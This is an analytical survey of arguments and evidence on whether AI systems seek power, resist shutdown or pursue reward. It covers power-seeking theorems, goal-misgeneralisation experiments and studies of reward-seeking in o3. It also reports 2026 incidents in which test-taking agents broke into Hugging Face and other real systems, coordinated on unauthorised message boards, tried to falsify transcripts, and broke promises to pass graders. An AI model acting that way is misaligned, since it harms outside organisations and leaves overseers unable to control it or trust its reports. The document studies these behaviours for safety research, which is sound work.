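The first agent is easy to please and wants to avoid the single bad outcome, so it chooses A. The second is hard to please and wants the single good outcome, so it chooses B. Tarsney's conditions allow a distribution in which nearly all agents resemble the first and another in which nearly all resemble the second. Someone who doesn't know which distribution applies can't predict whether a random agent will prefer A or B. Nor could they use the theorems to predict whether it prefers money to freedom, or a large computer to a small army.

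The problem largely disappears for an agent that could get absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Both agents in the table would then get 1, the highest possible score, and no agent could do better with any other option. The hard-to-please agent has more to gain, because it can expect only 1/2 from option B. It would try for absolute power as long as the risk of failure was below 50%, even if failure left it with nothing. The easy-to-please agent already gets 1 from option A, so it has no reason to take any risk.

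Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive to an agent as absolute power. The theorems therefore predict more about an agent with a good chance of overcoming all opposition than about one in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't get everything they want and seeking more power is risky. Russell and Zador disagreed about a similar question in 2019, namely how strong the robot would be compared with everyone around it.

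Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends order a pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney doesn't argue that developers will find it hard to give AI systems good goals, or that the goals of real systems will be anything like random.

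### Gallow's three biases

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow uses similar methods and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent that assigns a random value to each complete way the world could turn out. The values are independent of one another and symmetric around the same average. In a single choice between two acts, with no later choices, such an agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. In that case, a random goal gives no reason to expect the agent to choose resources, better technology or even survival.

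Gallow found three exceptions. The first is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, which he proved for values that follow a bell curve. Suppose the values of results have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The value of an act with one certain result then also has a standard deviation of 1. The value of an act that leads to any of four results with equal probability is the average of their values, so its standard deviation is only 1/2. The certain act is more often very good or very bad, so when there are three or more acts to choose from, it is more likely to be the best and also more likely to be the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the agent chooses one of three acts, with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%.

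The second is a bias towards keeping its present desires. Suppose the agent will later choose between a and b, and could first change its desires in a way that would make it choose a. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two possibilities, while changing them gives it a third, which may be better or worse. When all three values come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two times in three. This agrees with the library agent's refusal to switch to newspapers.

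The third is a bias towards actions that leave more choices for later. Suppose the agent is offered one of five prizes each day, and the game ends when it takes one. If it values each prize independently, the first prize is the best one time in five, so the agent waits four times in five, by the same count as in the opening example.

Gallow doubts that these biases support Bostrom's conclusion that a superintelligent machine would by default lead to an existential catastrophe. A bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. Each time it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette, so an agent with random desires will probably play.

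It is also unclear whether the biases make an agent more or less likely to act against people. People might threaten the agent's future choices, but they also give it many of the choices it has. A world without people might be more predictable, but trying to get rid of them leaves a lot to chance, because the outcome depends on how they respond. Even if the biases made such an attempt more likely than some harmless act, it could still be very unlikely. Gallow compares this to asking someone for a number between one and a billion. The person is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

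Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney treats dying and surviving but doing nothing as the same lottery, so survival can only add to what the agent has. Gallow treats them as different worlds, and the agent may like one and hate the other. Tarsney's assumption fits an agent that cares only about results outside itself, such as the number of catalogued books, while Gallow's fits an agent that might care about anything, including how it gets its results.

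Gallow also warns that a careless definition can make it trivially true that power is useful. If power means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, but so is a free birthday candle. Tarsney answers that his definition doesn't refer to the agent's particular ends, and that his results go beyond showing that power is useful, because they imply that agents will take risks to get it.

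### Nine harmless states

Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a network of states, which he calls Dreamland. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. It can move between any two of these states, but it can never leave the network.

If Dreamland has nine states and the counting example is otherwise unchanged, there are twelve final states. The best of them is in Dreamland with probability 3/4, so an agent with random rewards leaves the outside world with that probability. Drawing a more detailed diagram therefore seems to turn a bias against leaving into an equally strong bias in favour of it.

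Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If a count of states is a good guide to what agents will do, then teaching them about Dreamland would make them harmless, and the danger is easy to remove. But if an intelligent agent would see that counting sheep in nine places is much the same as counting them in one, then the count is a poor guide, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

A defender of the theorems can answer that the count should include only differences the agent cares about. If the agent values all nine Dreamland states equally, they share a single reward, and the chance that Dreamland is best falls back to one in four. But the same rule applies to the three states on the other side, and if the agent values them equally too, the odds become even. The theorems don't determine how many differences an agent cares about, because that is part of what nobody knows about its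 goal.

Another reply is that real agents can usually put off shutting down. In Thorstad's diagram, an agent that goes elsewhere can never enter Dreamland later. If it could, staying on would give it a choice of all twelve final states, while entering Dreamland now would give it only nine. A patient agent then couldn't lose by staying on, however many states the designers added to Dreamland. This follows from Tarsney's first result, without counting states. But staying on would be strictly better only when the best state is outside Dreamland, which happens one time in four. The rest of the time the agent would gain nothing by waiting, and if it were even slightly impatient, it would enter Dreamland at once.

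Dreamland also wouldn't work as a safety measure for an agent with a goal in the outside world. The library agent gets no points for counting sheep, so it has no reason to enter. If designers could make it value Dreamland, they could presumably make it value shutdown directly. Even so, Thorstad's example shows that a figure such as 3/4 depends on how someone divides the world into states, so we can't use it to estimate how often real agents would resist shutdown.

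### What rearranged values say about one agent

Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He describes an agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state 2 or less. This agent shuts itself down, although many rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown. Even an agent that is uncertain about its reward acts on its actual beliefs about that reward rather than on rearranged ones.

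The rearrangements could also matter if the agent might easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad argues that this is often implausible. Suppose a person meets an old lady and values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. A crime is the best option in 18 of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four actions. Yet nobody would conclude that the person was lucky not to be a criminal, or that adding more possible crimes to the list would make the person more likely to commit one. Upbringing and moral understanding shaped the person's values, and Thorstad expects training to shape an intelligent machine's values in a similar way, even if imperfectly.

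The best reply is that the theorems describe what to expect when training fails to instil the intended goal. Suppose training succeeds 95% of the time and the system then accepts shutdown. In the other 5% of cases the system ends up with a random goal and, by the opening count, stays on three times in four, so the overall chance that it resists shutdown is 0.05 × 0.75 = 3.75%. That would be far too high for a system powerful enough to do permanent harm. Tarsney similarly says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

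But the theorem supplies only the 0.75 in this calculation. If staying on led to 99 final states, the overall chance would rise only from 3.75% to 4.95%, but if developers failed 20% of the time instead of 5%, it would rise to 15%. The calculation also assumes that failed training produces a goal resembling a random draw, which the theorems do not support. The goal might instead be close to the intended one and lead the agent to respond to shutdown in the same way. Or it might be more likely than a random goal to favour staying on, because developers train agents for tasks that, like the library agent's, an agent can finish only while it is running.

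The theorems are therefore most useful for answering the claim that a machine could seek power only if somebody had built in a human-like drive. They show that, for a wide range of goals, the structure of a situation can favour avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. They are much less useful for predicting what a particular system will do, because its designers and training have already narrowed the range of goals it might have.

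Turner has also questioned how reward functions relate to the goals of trained systems. Turner and colleagues used optimal policies to represent highly intelligent agents, and left extending the theory to the policies real systems learn for later work. In a footnote to their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge using "reward function" loosely for a trained agent's goals, and cite Turner's argument from the same year that even capable training methods do not necessarily produce networks that try to maximise reward. Reward changes the network during training, and the changed network may pursue something else in new situations. If that is right, a theorem about the best policy for a reward function describes a perfect maximiser of that function, and a system trained with the same function may behave differently.

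## Whether trained systems maximise anything

The library agent compares the expected scores of its options, and AlphaZero's search does much the same at every move. Developers don't build such a comparison into a language model. They train a network until its behaviour scores well, but the score is part of the training process. The trained network may aim at that score, at something else, or at nothing in particular.

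### What a reward does to a network

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and the training process uses a number, the reward, to strengthen or weaken what it did. Suppose a network plays a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for touching a coin. At one spot, the network presses "right" half the time. The simplest methods adjust the log-odds of an action, which is log(p/(1 − p)) for an action with probability p, and so 0 here. After each run, training adds

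learning rate × reward × (1 − p)

to the log-odds of the action the network took. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first coin adds 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.5, which raises the probability of pressing right from 50% to 62%. The next coin adds 0.38 and raises it to 71%. A run without a coin changes nothing. Real networks have no separate setting for each action, so training adjusts millions of parameters together, in whatever direction makes the actions of a successful run more likely.

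The reward is only a multiplier in this sum. The network usually doesn't receive it as an input, and when training ends, the rewards stop but the network keeps pressing right. The adjustment also doesn't depend on why the network pressed right. It strengthens whatever led to the press, whether the network recognised the coin, presses right everywhere, or predicted that touching the coin would please whoever keeps the score.

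For this reason Alex Turner, whose theorems on power came up earlier, argued in 2022 that a trained system need not aim at reward. *Two notions of a goal*, an online essay that discusses his claim, distinguishes the metric used to judge success in training from the state that the trained agent tries to reach. After training, only the second still guides the agent's actions. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of evolution, which selected people for how many descendants they left, although people tend to care more about food or love.

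According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the writer gwern disagreed with Turner's conclusion and thought that a broad range of reinforcement learning methods do make reward the target. AlphaZero supports gwern's view, because its designers gave it a search that looks for winning moves. Language models are a harder case. They have no built-in search of this kind, but they learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. A thought such as "the tests will check this" can therefore occur early in reinforcement learning, which can strengthen it if it leads to a high score.

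### Four agents with the same score

Training on the coin game could produce at least four kinds of agent. One has only habits that scored well, such as jumping when an obstacle appears. Another has the intended goal of getting the coin. A third has a correlated goal, meaning one that coincided with reward during training, such as reaching the right-hand end. The last is reward-seeking, meaning it chooses the actions it believes its grader rewards.

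| Result of training | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in the middle | Agent learns that the grader now pays for standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habits | Gets the coin | Repeats familiar moves | Repeats familiar moves |
| Intended goal | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Correlated goal | Gets the coin | Runs past it to the end | Runs to the end |
| Reward-seeking | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Stands still |

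If the coin is always at the end during training, all four agents earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour any of them. Which one training produces depends on which is easiest for the network to learn.

Langosco and colleagues ran this experiment with CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels full of enemies and obstacles. They trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that had lost its abilities would have died or got stuck.

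The game rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, so the reward was correct and this failure differs from optimising a bad proxy. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that a developer can specify a goal perfectly and still get an agent that pursues another.

More varied training helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But in a maze game where a mouse had to reach some cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to vary the cheese's position over quite a large area in training before the mouse stopped heading for the usual corner.

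A small amount of variety isn't always enough, because an agent with the wrong goal may lose little reward. If the coin is out of place in 2% of levels, an agent that always runs right still gets at least 98% of the possible reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for a high average reward can leave the wrong goal in place when such levels are rare enough. It proposes training the agent to minimise its largest shortfall in reward on any level, instead of its average shortfall. An agent that runs past the coin then does badly however rare those levels are. In theory this removes the problem, but in experiments it sometimes only reduced it.

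Another of Langosco's games is relevant to instrumental goals. The agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and during training there were twice as many chests as keys. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Collecting keys had been useful in training and had become a goal in its own right. If the same happened with money or computing power, a system could go on collecting them without calculating that they would help. A maze game is only slight evidence that this would happen.

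The agents in these games also differed from the library agent in a more basic way. Each had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned a different goal from the critic, so the agent was not acting on its own estimates of value, as a maximiser would.

### Whether exploitation forces an agent to maximise

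Inconsistent preferences might disappear as systems become more capable, because they can make an agent lose money through what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers juice to tea, coffee to juice, and tea to coffee, and will pay a trader a penny to swap its drink for one it prefers. It starts with tea, pays for juice, pays for coffee, and then pays to get its tea back. It has lost three pence and has the same drink as before, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

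John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility if its preferences meet a few conditions. The agent must be able to compare any two options, have no loops in its preferences like the one above, and treat gambles consistently. According to the coherence argument, anyone who breaks these conditions can be exploited, and a capable agent would notice this and correct its preferences, so capable agents will behave as maximisers.

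The weakest step is the assumption that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose an agent has no preference between a catalogue ordered by subject and one ordered by author. Adding an index improves the author catalogue, but the agent still has no preference between it and the subject catalogue. The agent can't value the two original catalogues equally, because it would then prefer the indexed one to both. Its preferences are incomplete, so no single scale of utility can represent them.

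A trader might offer this agent the subject catalogue in exchange for the improved author catalogue, and then the plain author catalogue in exchange for the subject one. If the agent accepted both trades, it would end up with something worse than it started with. It can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option it has already given up. It then makes the first trade and refuses the second, avoiding exploitation without becoming a maximiser. A defender of the argument can reply that every trade restricts what the agent may do later, so over time it may come to act as though it had ranked every option. How complete that apparent ranking becomes depends on which offers the agent gets.

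The agent also loses nothing from its circular preferences if nobody ever exploits them by offering it the three drinks in the right order. Training removes inconsistencies that lower the training score, but may leave others in place. Thorstad, citing the philosopher Adam Bales, makes the more general point that many arguments about what AI agents will pursue assume that they maximise something like expected utility, an assumption that may not be obviously true.

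Even if the coherence argument succeeded, it would predict very little, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches on the spot maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Omohundro's conclusions depend on a maximiser that pursues a fairly simple goal about the outside world over time.

Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether training produces consistent preferences. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Some agents learned one goal, and others learned a second goal after the first. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of these objects had colours or shapes that no agent had met in training.

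To test for consistency, they gave every object a score and assumed that the difference between two scores determined how often the agent would choose one over the other. If A scores one point more than B, for example, the agent should pick A 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, it should pick A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Guessing would be right for about half.

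The agents' preferences were thus fairly consistent, although training had not required this. After training on a second goal, the agents were still drawn to features of the first, so they did not simply pursue the goal that their latest training rewarded. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the order of training. These agents were small networks in toy mazes, so their consistency is weak evidence about language models.

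### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Training a language model on many kinds of task can push it towards seeking reward, because the goals differ from task to task but doing what the grader rewards always works. The coin agent's training lacked this pressure. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), a team from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, tried to measure reward-seeking directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

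A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't reliably distinguish them, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. Telling the model what the grader prefers doesn't either, because models often recognise a test. When GPT-5.5, a recent OpenAI model, was shown a grader and a user with opposite preferences, it treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

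The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs about which style of computer code a grader rewards by training it on thousands of fake articles, memos and textbook passages they had written. The documents described only what the grader and others preferred, and never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, so the model had no example to copy.

One choice of style concerned two equivalent ways to build a list in the programming language Python, a comprehension or a loop. The researchers made two copies of a model. One learned that the grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other learned the reverse. The grader gap is then

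(rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers loops).

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users instead has a negative gap, and one whose style doesn't depend on either belief has a gap of zero.

The experiment has to give users the opposite preference to the grader's. Otherwise, a model could follow the grader because it infers that users want the same thing. A model made a similar inference in earlier trials, when the researchers taught models about only one party at a time. It had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, and when it learned that European law favoured comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must agree and switched to comprehensions.

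To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it still worked for the grader and leadership models, but the user model slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had favoured the grader to begin with.

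They then applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that trained for capability and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over users, leadership and a fictional European law grew between the early and late stages. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to whatever it read. The rise was clear on some tasks but uncertain on others.

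Another test tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
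|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise about as often before it had read any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so learning this hardly changed its behaviour. Learning that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest, even though it had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

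The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained to reward-hack by rewriting test files to pass coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average grader gap on comprehensions rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 to 15. The fake documents never mentioned rewriting tests, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to rewrite tests.

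### What the grader gap leaves open

Even a faint preference for pleasing the grader could produce the 86-point gap, because the two ways of building a list are equally good. The promise test is better evidence of how strong this preference is, because in that test the tendency conflicted with honesty and the leadership's wishes. Neither test shows that a model searches through its options for the one with the highest expected reward.

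The tests also don't show whether a model seeks approval as an end or as a means. One model might value its grader's approval for its own sake, while another might seek it to avoid further training that would change its goals. Both would follow the grader in these experiments, but they could behave very differently once no grader had power over them, because the second would no longer have a reason to please anyone. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both motives.

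Acting on a belief about the grader is also different from pursuing the reward for its own sake. In the coding-style tests, the model could finish the task and satisfy the grader at the same time, whereas Turner's claim concerns systems that would choose the reward even if it meant leaving the task undone. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's own summary of the work, gives an example that comes closer to this. A late version of the model had to produce a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4. This single example doesn't show how often such behaviour occurs.

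The evidence for a rise during training comes from a single run, mostly on short and simple tasks. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the researchers had to revise the documents many times before the method worked reliably. The results are for versions of o3 without safety training, so they can't be applied directly to the model the public used.

### Consistent and erratic failures

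If a system pursues the wrong goal, its failures should point in the same direction. *The Hot Mess of AI*, by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), asks whether they do. It splits a model's error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that always answers 3 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half also has a squared error of 9, but its average answer is right, so all of the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". It is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second.

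The researchers measured what share of each model's error came from variance. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, repairs to real software, and questions about risky AI behaviour. That share rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but it also held when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question.

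Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep going there reliably. Averaging several answers cut the variance, but a system acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

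Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. They argue this partly on the grounds that very few of the possible ways a system could behave amount to optimising a fixed objective. This argument has the same weakness as the counts of goals in the power-seeking theorems, because training doesn't select a behaviour at random.

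The measurements are also only indirect evidence about goals. A student who badly wants to pass an exam will still guess when the questions are too hard, and may give different answers on different days. Erratic mistakes on difficult questions may come from limited skill rather than the lack of a goal. The models date from 2025 and had little to gain on these tasks by pursuing the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for these tasks matched what people wanted. They worry that where objectives don't match, bias would come to dominate as models improve.

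The promise test was a task of that other kind. We can count a broken promise as an error of 1 and a kept one as 0, and treat the runs as repeated attempts at one task. A model that breaks its promise with probability p then has an error of p, of which p² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance, so variance makes up 1 − p of the total. When the grader rewarded finishing, variance made up 60% of the error for the early o3 model and 13% for the late one, so more training had made this failure more consistent. A model can therefore be erratic on hard problems and still break its promises quite predictably when it expects a reward for doing so.

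### Understanding a wish and acting on it

Thorstad doubts that AI systems will have catastrophic goals, partly because language models understand people well. GPT-4o, for example, refused to give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. He accepts that developers could get a goal badly wrong if they had to write it as a simple formula, but he thinks language models can infer what a request leaves unsaid. When he asked GPT-4o about the agent that hoarded keys, it explained that the game gives points for chests. He expects goals to misgeneralise less as systems learn from a wider range of situations.

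This is a good reason not to expect language models to repeat the mistakes of small networks that had learned nothing outside their game. The coin agent could not have learned that its designers cared about the coin, because in every level it had seen, running right worked just as well as going for the coin. A language model can learn what its developers want, but it can still act differently.

The late o3 model did this in one of the promise tests. In its written reasoning, it recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure even if the task gets done. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests and that an honest answer would fail them. It promised never to use the editing tool, used it, and did not tell the supervisor. Højmark and colleagues picked this example because it was clear, so we can't tell from it how often the model recalled the leadership's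 view and then went against it.

Thorstad could fairly answer that breaking a promise about an editing tool is very different from infecting humanity, and that this model had no safety training, which is meant to make models act on what they understand. But GPT-4o's refusal to give everyone tumours can't show that such training succeeded. A model that cared only about its grader, and not about people, would also refuse, since any sensible grader would reward the refusal.

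## What AI agents have done to reach a goal

A model loses nothing by refusing a harmful plan in conversation, so the behaviour of an agent stuck on a real task is better evidence of what it will do to succeed. In 2026, several such agents broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with their tasks. All were taking tests of hacking skill, so their instructions told them to break into something, but not into these systems.

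### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of secret data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Within a week, about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached private records and code. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal-only research model and says the models had reduced safeguards.

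Three investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, then spent six days at OpenAI. They read the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

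Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete. The ExploitGym paper estimates that in 30 to 40% of the tasks, the specified weakness doesn't lead to the flag. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper and concluded from it that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

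This mistake led to the attack. The agents wanted to make a calculated flag look like an honest success, so they needed to know how the grader worked, and they hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's private data. Wijk and colleagues found that most agents mainly wanted information about the grader, whereas Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers to the test. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the grader, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail.

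This resembles the reward-seeking that researchers had measured in o3, because the agents acted on a belief about what their grader would accept. Much depended on that belief, since an agent aiming only for a high score, with correct information about how OpenAI's grader worked, would have submitted the calculated flag and stopped.

Few of the agents seem to have compared expected scores carefully. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. In the same sample of 100, 66 showed a broader interest in passwords or shared computing resources, and 44 were exploring whatever they could reach. The agents had many different tasks but sought the same kinds of access, roughly as instrumental convergence predicts. They all faced the same grader, though, so the similarity in their behaviour is weaker evidence than if their obstacles had also differed.

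### Aims beyond the task

Some of these agents put their own runs at risk, although self-preservation comes first on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. Learning more about the grader sometimes required an experiment that could crash an agent or ruin its task. Agents recruited other agents to volunteer for these experiments, usually ones that had little time left or already expected to fail. One volunteer still had a very large budget but reasoned that its chances of success might be close to zero anyway.

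A maximiser with no chance of success loses nothing by volunteering, so even a slight inclination to help others would be enough to make it volunteer. That can't explain all of the agents' behaviour, because many also shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some accepted a real loss. They wrote about helping their "peers" and the "collective", an aim beyond their assigned tasks that nobody had told them to pursue. One researcher suggested that this aim came from earlier training in which agents had to cooperate, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate that explanation.

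They found no sign that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face for its own sake. One of the main organisers asked others to look for a link between Hugging Face's machines and the programs in their tasks. When the others found none, the organiser seemed to lose interest, though its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's own report, likewise concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune.

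Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But more than 90% of the agents that were active on the message board shortly before the attack joined it. One acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds but said it was continuing because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. None of the agents tried to alert a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it.

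At least 20% of the agents showed an interest in falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. They said they wanted to deceive the automated grader. Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents were reasoning about how to avoid detection by people. This suggests that the agents mostly weren't trying to deceive people, but a falsified transcript could still mislead people who rely on it to find out what an agent has done.

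The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Its analysis tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also did not study how training had produced the behaviour.

Safeguards would probably have made a difference. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. But the incident was not isolated. Researchers told the METR team that OpenAI's models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out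 of their test environments.

### Seven runs by Claude models

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it open. They also weren't told which systems were off limits, and the safeguards used on Anthropic's public models were switched off for these runs.

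| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside machines installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its target's; in the worst run, copied user data and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
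| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and read one person's private information | It used up its budget |

Anthropic believes that all 15 machines in the first case belonged to security companies that install new software to check it. The case could have been much worse if the machines had belonged to other users.

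In all seven runs the model was trying to find its flag. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide what they had done. Mythos 5 did look for money without being asked to, but only as a step towards the flag. It needed a phone number to open an account, so it searched for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials to buy a number. When the search failed, it found a way to continue without the money, so there is no sign that it valued money for its own sake.

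Two of the models were ready to give up. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task. The command didn't work, and it tried seven more times during the run. The internal research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down. Anthropic later replayed that moment with an added instruction that the model could end an impossible task without a penalty, and it gave up within four turns in every replay. The imaginary agent that had to make ten paperclips kept checking them because any gain in certainty was worth having. The two models did not behave this way, at least when stopping carried no penalty. These cases don't show what they would do if stopping lowered their score.

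### When researchers changed the evidence

Anthropic blames recklessness, which it defines as a tendency to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm, and biased reasoning, which it defines as interpreting evidence selectively to justify one's actions. To see how they differ, suppose finishing the task is worth 1, stopping is worth 0, and attacking a real system subtracts h. If the agent thinks the target is real with probability p, the expected value of continuing is 1 − ph, so it continues as long as p is below 1/h. If h is 100, it stops once p passes 1%. If h is 1.25, it continues until it is 80% sure that the target is real. A reckless agent has a low h, while biased reasoning keeps p too low. Either can lead to the same attack, but changing the evidence can help to tell them apart.

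Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the transcripts with edited information. Opus 4.7 already had information that its target was a real company, and it usually treated the company as having agreed to take part.

| What the researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| More evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
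| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

With the notice, Opus 4.7 mostly just read pages or user data, and did anything more serious in only 2% of replays. Its behaviour depended on having permission, but it hardly ever checked whether it had any. When the researchers asked who had authorised the attack, it admitted every time that nobody had.

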